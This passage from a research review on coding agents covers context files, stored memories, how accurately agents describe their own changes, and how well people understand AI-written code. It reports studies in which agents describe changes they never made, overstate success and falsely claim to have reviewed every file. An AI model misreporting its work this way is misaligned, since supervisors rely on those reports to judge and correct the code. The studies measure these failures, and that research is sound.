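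That sentence would cause trouble in some of Ghimire and Damian's projects. Xu and Wu always made the file the outdated source, but in the MUI project the file stated a goal that the code had not yet reached. An agent that always follows existing code might add a 133rd import of the library the team is trying to remove. To choose correctly, the agent has to know whether a line is an old description or a new goal. A supervisor who was there when the team decided to drop MUI knows this without looking it up. Ghimire and Damian suggest marking such rules as goals and listing the current exceptions. Until teams do so, the request to report each conflict may be the more valuable half of Xu and Wu's sentence, because the report goes to someone who might know which source is right.

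Stale files cause trouble in real projects too. *Codified Context* (2026) describes at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with a recent reorganisation. Its remedy is a script that warns the agent at the start of a session if source files have changed but the documents about them haven't. Xu and Wu report that for 24 days, the AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's public Codex repository told agents to update a deleted document.

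### Whether context files help agents

Context files don't seem to help agents solve many more tasks, whether or not the files are accurate. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. Four agents tried each task with no context file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' file. The agents also tried 300 SWE-bench tasks with and without generated files.

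The generated files lowered the average resolve rate by 2% on the lesser-known projects and by 0.5% on SWE-bench. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three effects are small enough to be due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised costs by 20% or more, and developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did use the context files. They used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost. Most of the context files included an overview of the repository, but the overviews didn't help the agents reach the relevant files any sooner. This fits the suspicion that an agent gains little from an overview it could produce itself.

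Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Claude resolved 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With only 17 tasks from three projects, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, so these figures are weak evidence by themselves. Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative because it describes two mistakes that nothing in a typical context file would have prevented. One agent built the right optimisation but put a bug in it, and another renewed an expired login when the task was to renew it before it expired.

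The studies disagree more about efficiency. Lulla and colleagues (2026), whose work Khatri discusses, found that AGENTS.md files reduced running time and the amount of text agents produced. One of Khatri's projects, whose context file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, suggests how this can happen. With the warning, Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per run instead of 3.67, and finished in about a quarter less time. Khatri found this pattern only after the fact, in five tasks. Still, it makes sense that a file can save an agent work by warning it about slow tests, or add work by asking it to run more tests.

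Tests also measure only part of what these files are for. A team may write "use our own wrapper for dates" to keep the code consistent, and a patch that ignores the rule can pass every test. Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which an architecture document made a model's code match the intended design more closely. Khatri leaves open whether files would help if they contained facts an agent can't infer, and Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that aren't already in the repository. Neither study tested files written that way.

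### Memories that build up over many tasks

Some harnesses keep stored memories, lessons saved from one task and retrieved for a later one, often without a person deciding what to keep. The ChainSWE benchmark carries the agent's own version of the repository from one task to the next, whereas *No Reset* restores the developers' code before each task. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) reports that ChainSWE's tasks change overlapping code.

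*CoReMem* (2026) presents a memory system that rates each part of a past session by how much it would save on the next task. On ChainSWE, three models resolved an average of 41% more tasks per token with this memory than without any. An agent that solved the same tasks with 29% fewer tokens would show the same gain, so the figure doesn't establish that memory helps agents solve more tasks. It does suggest that memory saves them some of the work of relearning the code.

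Saving more lessons doesn't always improve an agent's performance. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, ran an agent through 12 rounds of code repair. When the harness sorted lessons by type of task and retrieved only the matching ones, the agent's average performance was 0.055 higher than when it never updated its memory and 0.063 higher than when it used a single memory for all tasks. The agent did slightly worse with the single memory than when it saved no new lessons, because a lesson from one kind of task could mislead it on another.

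Lessons can also be wrong from the start. *Learning to Commit* (2026) warns that agents that reflect on their own failed attempts without knowing the right answer tend to reinforce their errors. Its method has the agent attempt a change from the project's history, compare its attempt with what the developers actually did, and write down what it learned. This requires a history of good human changes, which a codebase like OpenAI's million-line one doesn't have.

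Bad lessons in an agent's memory are also harder to undo than bad code. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that a coding agent's repository already lets a team return to an earlier version, but that the memory systems don't use this ability. A supervisor can revert a faulty commit, and the agent may still remember the reasoning behind it.

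## How accurately agents describe and document their own changes

When an agent finishes a change, it describes the work in a pull request or a closing message. It may also write documentation and comments that stay in the repository, and it answers when a supervisor asks why the code is the way it is. A supervisor who doesn't read the code learns about it mainly from these texts, so a mistake in them easily misleads the supervisor about the system.

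### Descriptions that don't fit the change

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 closed pull requests that five agents had opened in open-source projects. They scored how well each description fit its change:

```
score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type
```

The scope part of the consistency score compares the length of a pull request's description with the amount of code that changed. The file-type part drops if, for example, the description mentions new tests but no test file changed. The last part checks whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below 0.61, which counts as highly inconsistent.

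The score is crude because it doesn't account for what the code does. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to calibrate it. About a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were not clearly misaligned, and it missed 45% of the ones that were, so the true share is probably somewhat higher than 1.7%.

The team then sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by what was wrong with them. In 45.4%, the agent described changes it never made, which the researchers call phantom changes. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only generic or placeholder text.

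*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a session in which a phantom change was partly implemented. An agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, including a button on a chart. It had built the tooltip and imported it into the chart's code, but never attached it to the button. A search of that file for the tooltip's name would still have returned a match.

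Maintainers merged 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The highly inconsistent ones that they merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for the others. Much of the difference in acceptance comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests. Maintainers merged only eight of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", so many of these pull requests may have been jobs that Copilot announced but never finished. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Inconsistency was still associated with both acceptance and merge time after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

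### Why similar wording proves little

Two other studies used pull requests from the same public collection, AIDev, to compare agents' descriptions with people's. Both used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from text so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Treated as vectors, similar lists point in nearly the same direction, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1.

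| Texts compared | Study | Agents (median) | People (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message and a message generated from the changed lines | Pham and Ghaleb | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Pull request description and commit messages | Pham and Ghaleb | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Pull request description and changed lines | Ogenrwot and Businge | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, conclude that agents are better than people at describing single commits but worse at summarising a whole pull request. GPT-4o's ratings add some support for the finding about commits, with a median of 4 out of 10 for agents' commit messages and 2 for people's. However, 4 is still a low score, and language models may prefer text written by other language models.

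The finding about summaries is weaker because the gap is only 0.02 and the comparison leaves out the code, so a description that repeats a wrong commit message would score well. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared descriptions with the changed lines and found that agents did slightly better. But they included only merged pull requests, which leaves out most of the highly inconsistent ones that Gong and colleagues found.

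Neither result shows that the descriptions are true. Suppose an agent describes the shop's new feature as "Cancelling an order refunds the customer and returns the items to stock", but the code never returns the items to stock. The description and the code are still both about orders, refunds and cancellation. An embedding mostly captures the subject, so a false statement about the right subject can score almost as high as a true one. Even the lowest score among the agents' descriptions in Ogenrwot and Businge's data was 0.72.

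Gong and colleagues tried using an embedding model to detect inconsistent pull request descriptions. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, but only about 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

Similarity is an even worse measure of completeness. An agent could describe the cancel button accurately and not mention that it had also changed how often the warehouse job runs. The omission would barely change the score, but the supervisor wouldn't learn about the other change until the next warehouse bill arrived.

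### Reports checked against the agent's log

A stricter test is to split an agent's report into separate claims and compare each one with the session log. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) explains that the agent's messages in a log reveal its intentions and claims, while the tool outputs show what happened.

Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions that developers agreed to publish, against the session logs. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it supported. The accuracy figures for their automatic detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were faulty.

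This is far more than 1.7%, mainly because the standards differ. A pull request that says "fixes the login error" and changes the login code would pass Gong and colleagues' score, but it would fail here if the log showed that the error was still there. A single faulty claim also puts a whole report in the 37%.

To see what kinds of claims go wrong, the team studied 339 other claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing substantial real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, and unnoticed errors may be of other kinds.

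Agents also misreport what they have read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents with 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files that fit comfortably in their context windows. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it, but agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

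Claude Opus 5 claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete reviews, and whenever it failed to mention a gap, it also made a false claim. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. These agents were reviewing files rather than changing them, but a supervisor relies on the same kind of statement when an agent reports that it checked every place where a function is used.

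Agents' admissions of failure look much more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their logs. The logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but a supervisor with little time should probably spend it checking claims of completion rather than admissions of failure.

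### Documentation and comments

Documentation has to stay accurate as the code changes, whereas a pull request description can go out of date without much harm because it describes one moment. Gao and Chen (2026) found in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* that 41.5% of 33,097 agent pull requests changed documentation. When a pull request changed both code and documentation over several commits, the code changed first 4.7 times as often as the documentation did. In 557 recorded sessions, they saw no agent explicitly use documentation to check whether the code was right.

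If an agent writes documentation by reading its own finished code, it may describe a bug as intended behaviour. The documentation will then match the code even though the code is wrong.

*Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of statements in generated documentation that the code supports. It used 20 existing Python projects, so the results concern agents describing other people's code. The overview that Claude Code writes with its `/init` command scored 0.845, so roughly one statement in six lacked support. DeepWiki, a commercial service that generates repository wikis, scored 0.815. Two systems that write docstrings, the comments that explain individual functions, scored about 0.90. A language model judged the statements, so small differences between these scores mean little.

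Existing systems also produced documents that contradicted one another. When one part of a program depended on another, the two descriptions conflicted in 13% of cases on average. These systems usually document each part without referring to the documents for other parts. The researchers' system keeps earlier documents in a shared memory and checks new ones against them. It raised the share of supported statements to between 0.97 and 0.98 and cut contradictions by about three quarters. So much of the inaccuracy seems to come from how the harness organises the work, and better harnesses could remove it.

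Statements about what a system is for are harder to check. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), human evaluators checked 114 requirements that a model had derived from code and marked as implemented, and found that seven (6.1%) were not. The rate was 10.3% for a student project and 1.8% for Mattermost, a large and mature chat platform. Mattermost's code may be clearer, but the paper also suggests that its complexity made false requirements harder for the evaluators to spot. If so, documentation of complex code may look more accurate than it is because reviewers miss more of the errors.

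Documentation that is partly wrong can still convey something about the design. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had models write requirements and architecture documents for existing projects from a map of the links between files and a few project documents. A judging model rated the results clear and consistent but less reliably correct. An agent then rebuilt 29 Python libraries, with and without these documents. The documents made no significant difference to the share of hidden tests that the new code passed, about a third either way, but they brought its division into modules closer to the original, raising the F1 score from 0.54 to 0.63. This gives some support to Knuth's side of the argument, at least for structure, because the documents conveyed part of the design that the tests did not capture.

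### Asking the agent why

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) comes closest to testing an agent's explanations of its own codebase. Over 25 sessions, Claude wrote all 21,000 lines of a tool that recovers message formats from compiled Apple programs, along with all its tests. Leith then split Claude's replies to the user into separate statements and had two language models check about 3,900 of them against the code, its history and the transcripts. A person reviewed 400 of the verdicts and agreed with at least 93% in every category.

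| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| A single fact, such as how many tests passed | 94.3% |
| How existing code works | 91.1% |
| What caused a problem | 89.3% |
| A proposed or completed fix | 79.4% |

The last figure understates Claude's accuracy because it counts every proposal the user declined as inaccurate. Excluding declined proposals raises it to 93.4%. Even with all proposals excluded, 23.0% of the replies contained at least one wrong statement. A supervisor who asks several questions a day will probably get a wrong answer within a week, and it will read much like the right ones.

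Some of the errors concerned things Claude had just seen. It told the user that certain functions ran "millions of times", 33 seconds after measuring 296,681 calls to the busiest one. On another occasion, the user couldn't find a file Claude had mentioned. Claude said the file was in its own sandbox, which the user's shell couldn't reach, then looked there and got the same error. Every attempt to create the file had silently failed. These results come from one project with one user and may differ for other kinds of software.

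An explanation can also be stated with more certainty as it passes from one agent to another. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a program played no sound. An agent delegated to assess the problem suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. The final report stated as fact that this component "doesn't carry audio data", though nothing in the log had isolated it as the cause. Of the 339 admitted claims, 25 presented a cause with more certainty than the evidence allowed.

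These studies test whether an explanation is correct or supported by the log, not whether the stated reason led the agent to write the code that way. Suppose an agent writes "I'll send the orders in batches because the warehouse charges for each transmission" and then does so. The log matches the explanation, but the agent might have chosen batches anyway because the surrounding code uses them. Smyth and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from misreported work, and cite earlier research in which models' explanations left out what had driven their answers. Researchers could replay the task without mentioning the warehouse's charges in the request and see whether the agent still chose batches, but none of the studies here did this for design decisions.

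Logs can also be incomplete. According to *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026), an agent may never state the conclusions that connect its evidence to its repair, so the paper's system reconstructs them. The reconstruction may be sensible, but it is an interpretation of the log, not a record of what the agent concluded at the time. Logs can also be deleted. Leith lost some transcripts because Claude Code's default setting had deleted them after 30 days. Without the log or a saved note, an agent in a new session can only guess why the change was made.

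### What an accurate description leaves out

If the agent describes the shop's cancel feature without mistakes, the supervisor learns that customers can now cancel within an hour, that cancelling refunds them and restocks the items, and that all the tests pass. This is enough information to compare the change with the request.

An agent's description of its change probably won't mention the designs it tried and dropped, or the files it never opened. It also may not show whether the passing tests were the project's own or ones the agent had just written. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, propose extracting such details from the agent's log and showing them beside the changed code, with a reference to the step each came from. They would label the agent's reasoning as its explanation, not as an observed fact. In their view, reviewers can find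 only partial answers to their questions about rationale in a log, and none of the specialised expertise that a review may need. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers make better decisions when shown these details.

Some of the missing information was never in the log, such as the customers' wish to correct an address. In the experiments in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), a written description helped a model work on a program only when it contained an intention or a rule that the code didn't show. A description that restates readable code is still useful to a supervisor who hasn't read the code, but it contains nothing they couldn't have learned by reading it.

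Reviewers can ask for more explanation of a change, but they seem to do so less when an agent wrote the code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), comments aimed at understanding a change made up 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code.

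## How well people understand code that an AI wrote for them

Reviewers may ask fewer questions about an agent's code because they already understand it, or because they have stopped trying to. Counting their comments can't distinguish the two, but several groups have directly tested people's understanding of code that an AI wrote for them. Most of these groups found that people understood the AI's code less well than code they had written themselves. The size of the gap depended heavily on how people had used the AI.

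### Errors in self-written, generated and unfamiliar code

The planted-error experiment by Oertel and colleagues, from November 2026, used a crossover design, in which each of the 35 participants looked for errors in their own code, in generated code and in code for a task they had only read about. This kept a few strong programmers in one group from distorting the comparison. Each task required a short piece of Java to remove the last line break from a text, turn percentages into grades, or calculate an invoice. The researchers randomized which task went with which condition, and in what order.

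| Code | Planted errors found | Seconds per error | Finds that participants credited to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 37.1 | 59.3% |
| Generated with the chat model | 80.0% | 60.4 | 34.3% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 108.5 | Not applicable |

A few very slow searches inflate these average times. A statistical model that reduces their influence gives 32.5 seconds per error in people's own code, 41.6 in generated code and 87.2 in code they had never seen. By these estimates, people took about 28% longer in generated code than in their own, and more than twice as long in unseen code as in generated code. The gap between generated and unseen code is well established, but the one between self-written and generated code only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.043). Participants also raised more false alarms in unseen code, where 12.7% of the places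 they marked as errors were fine, compared with about 3% in the other two conditions.

Generated code falls in the middle because producing it takes some of the same mental work as writing it. People who write a program choose its design, make mistakes and fix them. Five participants said their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look. People who prompt a model still have to explain the task, judge the answer and fit it into the program. The grade task took more work than that, because the model had failed it on the first attempt in all ten of the researchers' trials. People who only read the description do none of this work.

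The middle position is also an average over people who worked very differently. Participants took longer to find errors when they had copied more of the finished code directly from the model, and when they had copied more of their prompt directly from the task description. Those who did both had worked with the code barely more than someone seeing it for the first time.

Part of the author's advantage is memory, which is not quite the same as understanding. Remembering a line helps a person notice that something has changed. But participants took the test in the same sitting, while a supervisor may return to the code after six months, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage would last.

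For one short program, using the model still saved time overall. It cut the average writing time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, while the later search took only 30 seconds longer than in self-written code. But the extra searching recurs every time somebody returns to the code, which reduces the one-time saving. Participants also missed more errors, and how much harm a missed error does depends on what the software is for.

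### When an agent edits the files itself

An agent adds the code it writes to the program, which people using a chat model have to do themselves. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the CABRA tests, compared 54 computer science students who used either an agent or a deliberately limited chatbot. Both ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

The students had 50 minutes to build a browser version of noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board with each player placing two symbols per turn. The agent edited their files, showed them the changes and summarised what it had done. The chatbot couldn't see the files and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so its users had to write or adapt the code by hand. The experiment compares two kinds of AI help and has no group that worked without AI.

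Agent users met more of the game's 15 requirements and finished sooner. They then did worse on 12 questions about their own code, with only short extracts to refer to.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

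Guessing would score 50% on the second question, so agent users could barely recognise their own programs. That result probably exaggerates the loss of understanding, because the two snippets do the same job and a person can understand a program without remembering which snippet it uses. The result in the third row is more serious, because an agent user who couldn't say what a function was for would struggle to judge whether a change to it was safe.

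The last row is surprising because predicting the effect of a change is close to what a supervisor has to do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions were too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how the website behaves. The questions support the first explanation. In one, participants saw a label in the page and the code that looks it up, and had to predict what would happen if only the label changed. Anyone who knows web programming could answer that from the extract, regardless of who wrote the program.

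The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, and this time everyone had only the chatbot. Only 16% had expected such a task. The two groups did about equally well, with agent users four percentage points ahead and a confidence interval from 16 points behind to 24 ahead. The researchers estimate that starting from a better program raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points, that weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20, and that a small direct effect made up the rest of the difference. This split is only an estimate, because the researchers assigned tools at random but could not assign comprehension.

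Comprehension also varied with how people reviewed the agent's edits. Six students who sometimes accepted edits automatically, by sending their next prompt without reviewing them, averaged 61.5% on the questions. Seven who sometimes approved changes file by file averaged 77.7%, still below the average for chatbot users. These groups are tiny, and the students who approved changes file by file had also done better on an earlier web-programming quiz (71% against 60%). The link remained after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but these students may have cared more about the code.

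The agent also hid differences in skill. Among chatbot users, students with higher quiz scores built better games. Among agent users, nearly everyone built a good game. The stronger students still understood their games better, but nobody could have seen that from the finished games alone.

### Experiments that found little or no loss

Oertel and colleagues summarise three other experiments from 2026. One of them, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, agrees with the results so far, while the other two complicate them. Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, and those with AI assistance scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had left the code-writing to the AI. The quiz tested what people had learned about the library, not how well they knew their own program.

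In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao and colleagues gave 15 people tasks in an existing codebase. GitHub Copilot improved their performance on the tasks, but the experiment found neither a gain nor a loss in their comprehension of the code. People who often checked their work understood the codebase much better.

Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 people and found no major difference in comprehension between working with AI and working without it. One group, which they call AI-steered, performed well only when it had the AI, and struggled with questions about the code and with new tasks. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, cite the same experiment to support the concern that productivity can hide lost understanding. Both can be true, because comprehension can fall in one group while the average stays the same. But the researchers didn't assign people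 to the AI-steered group, and programmers who already found the code hard may have relied on the AI more.

| Experiment | People | What the test covered | Effect of AI on understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | A short program they had just produced | Moderate loss |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | A small website they had just produced | Large loss on three of four kinds of question |
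| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | A library new to them | Loss, mostly among those who delegated |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | An existing codebase | No improvement |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | Comprehension and transfer tasks | No major difference on average |

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. The loss of understanding for generated code barely reached significance with 35 people, so experiments with 15 or 21 could easily miss an equally large one. The kind of code probably matters too. When people use AI to write a new program, they miss what they would have learned by writing it themselves. In an existing codebase, other people wrote most of the code whether or not they use AI, so they have less to lose.

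Many supervisors are in a situation closer to the second one. This suggests that a supervisor who joins a project full of other people's code may lose little understanding by using an agent, while one who starts a new system with an agent gives up the chance to know it as well as if they had written it.

### Approving wrong code with confidence

A supervisor has to decide whether code is correct, which is harder than saying what it is for. A model can reduce this work by writing assertions, short checks that raise an error if a stated condition doesn't hold. The supervisor can then review the assertions instead of the whole program, if they can tell good assertions from bad ones.

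*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, could judge assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each participant saw ten functions, each with one assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. They gave the right answer for 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, whether or not their answer was right.

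One function returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. Its faulty assertion does not remove duplicates from the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion raises an error because it requires two 1s. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

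In this experiment about half of the assertions were wrong. Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct ones and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, so an assertion they approved had about a 59% chance of being right, compared with about 50% for all the assertions. People who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and people who accepted one took 97, so hurrying may explain some of the mistakes. Neither years of programming nor practice in writing assertions predicted who did well.

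The researchers also added comments explaining the assertions. Even with accurate comments, participants did not do significantly better than with none. They were least accurate when the comment described only part of what the assertion checked, at 54.3%, compared with 62.7% with no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but participants did significantly worse with partial comments than with exact ones. Partial comments also raised their confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5.

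This matters because supervisors who rely on an agent's description of its work might become both less accurate and more confident when the description leaves something out, such as a change to the warehouse job. The experiment tested comments on single assertions, so it supports this concern only indirectly.

The overconfidence seems to contradict the other experiments, in which people had some idea of how much they understood. In the studies by Oertel and colleagues and Balepur and colleagues, people who rated their understanding higher also tended to do better on the tests. The results may differ because the experiments asked different questions. People can often tell that they know one program less well than another, because they remember how much attention they paid to each, but they get no sign when they misread a line.

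Oertel and colleagues asked 33 participants to rate their generated code and their own code after producing the programs. Eighteen gave both the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher, and three rated it lower. One participant attributed their difficulty to the code being machine-written and said the unfamiliar program had been easier because a person wrote it, but a model had also written the unfamiliar program.

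### Lost understanding on real projects

Experiments last an hour or two, so they can't show what happens when a team relies on agents for months. Interviews and surveys can, though they depend on what people notice and choose to report.

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources that were not peer-reviewed, mostly articles by working developers. These writers describe being unable to explain functions they had merged and avoiding parts of a system they no longer trusted. One says that a ten-minute repair becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Another points out that teams may blame messy code when the real problem is that they no longer understand it, as the student team in Storey's example did.

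The review describes how cognitive debt looks to people who are worried about it, but it does not show how common the problem is. Developers without the problem have little reason to write about it. The accounts are also not fully independent, since many respond to a post by Storey from early 2026, although the reviewers left out sources that merely repeated her position.

People in another interview study knew they were building up this debt, which these writers often say goes unnoticed. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* One interviewee hadn't written a line of code in six months but had submitted more than 100,000 lines. Another said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code", and explained that there was no choice but to keep moving.

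Some of these teams no longer try to regain their understanding of the code when something breaks. One interviewee said, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". They ask the agent to diagnose and fix the bug, then run the existing tests to see whether anything else has broken. In effect, they are assuming that the agent understands the code better than they do.

In Leith's project, about one in ten of Claude's statements about causes was inaccurate. A team that can't follow the code can identify those statements only by running tests, and if the tests miss the fault, the wrong explanation goes uncorrected. Lyu and colleagues asked survey respondents to rate 12 practices for handling various problems in agent development. Handing maintenance back to the AI ranked last, with 53.9% rating it effective. By contrast, 83.5% approved of having agents stop and ask a person when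 they lack knowledge, though this works only as long as someone has that knowledge.

An alternative from the same study is for a team to keep the specifications, tests and tools but not the code, and have an agent generate the program again when it needs to change. About two thirds of respondents rated this effective, although the researchers describe it as something one interviewee envisioned. This resembles Naur's advice to discard a dead program and start again, but it assumes that the specifications record the reasons that matter. In the shop, a newly generated program would still send orders at the wrong times if nobody had written down what the warehouse charges.

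Surveys suggest that developers commonly have only a partial understanding of code an AI wrote for them. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they didn't understand afterwards. That figure counts anyone this has happened to, so it doesn't measure how much of their code they don't understand. Only 25% said they read every line carefully before running the code. The share was between 10% and 13% among people with up to seven years' experience and about half among those with more. Careful readers also reported accepting fewer bugs, but both how carefully they read and how many bugs they accepted were self-reported.

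LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe about code review, and 325 finished the survey. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...* that 26% were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (58%) said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

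CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if readers conclude that people can't keep up. The 26% figure includes only those who were *very* confident, so some of the other 74% may have been fairly confident. Since the programmers who judged assertions were about equally confident when right and when wrong, the 26% may not understand the code any better than the rest. The 58% is easier to interpret. Someone who knows what a change is for but not how it works can notice that the shop needed an address form instead of a cancel button, but would probably miss that items from a cancelled order never return to stock.

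### Attempts to preserve understanding

Developers have proposed many remedies. A review by Tavantzis and colleagues lists several, including never generating more code than one can review in a sitting, holding regular walkthroughs, and having two developers retype and discuss a complicated algorithm that an agent wrote. Another is a comprehension gate, in which an agent quizzes the developer about a change and blocks it until they can explain it. The review did not test these remedies.

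Psychology offers some support for the quiz. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues (2021) in which people who let a tool do part of a memory task performed better at the time but worse on a surprise memory test. When the researchers warned people about the test, the loss almost vanished, even though they still had to use the tool. The task wasn't programming, but a developer who expects questions may also pay more attention to what the agent writes. The two coding experiments that tested people on programs they had just produced didn't warn them about the test, so they may overstate the loss for a supervisor who expects to explain the code.

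People might also understand an agent's code better if it were shorter and written in a style they know. Agent users in the website experiment had longer JavaScript files than chatbot users, about 125 lines against 83, partly because their games did more. Within the agent group, students with shorter files and fewer comments understood their code better. Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers at work and found that comprehension depended less on seniority than on whether they had written the code or it followed a convention their team shared. Some of these teams had installed the same instruction files on every machine so that agents would write in the house style, which leaves a supervisor who knows that style less to work out in each new file. Neither study tested whether changing the code's length or style improves understanding.

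In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built and tested an interface meant to help people understand code that an AI wrote for them. It shows a diagram of the project beside the chat with the agent. Each box represents something the program does, such as detecting duplicate payments in an expense tracker, and labelled arrows show how the parts affect one another. A model draws the diagram from the code and updates it after each change. Boxes blink while the agent works on the files behind them, and a person can click on one to read about it or request a change.

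Sixteen developers used the same agent to make three successive changes to a version of Python-Markdown, an open-source library. Half had the diagram and half had only the chat. They then answered questions for about 20 minutes, with the project still open for reading. Out of 16 points for questions about the features they had just requested, the median score was 6.0 with the diagram and 5.5 without, practically no difference.

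| Score | With the diagram | Chat only | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features they had asked for, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 | +0.03 (-0.49 to +0.53) |
| How parts relate, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 | +0.45 (-0.15 to +0.81) |
| Exact places in the code, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | -0.45 (-0.80 to +0.12) |

The last column is Cliff's delta, which compares every diagram user with every chat-only developer. It is the share of pairs in which the diagram user scored higher minus the share in which the chat-only developer did. A value of 0 means no overall difference, and 1 means that every diagram user outscored every chat-only developer. The diagram may have taught people more about how the parts relate and less about where they are, which makes sense because it leaves out the files. But all three intervals include zero, so chance could also explain the pattern.

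The clearest difference was in speed. Developers without the diagram took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, compared with 0.4 minutes for those with it. Chou and colleagues think the diagram helped people apply what they had understood in one task to the next. The comprehension scores give that explanation little support, and the comparison was exploratory.

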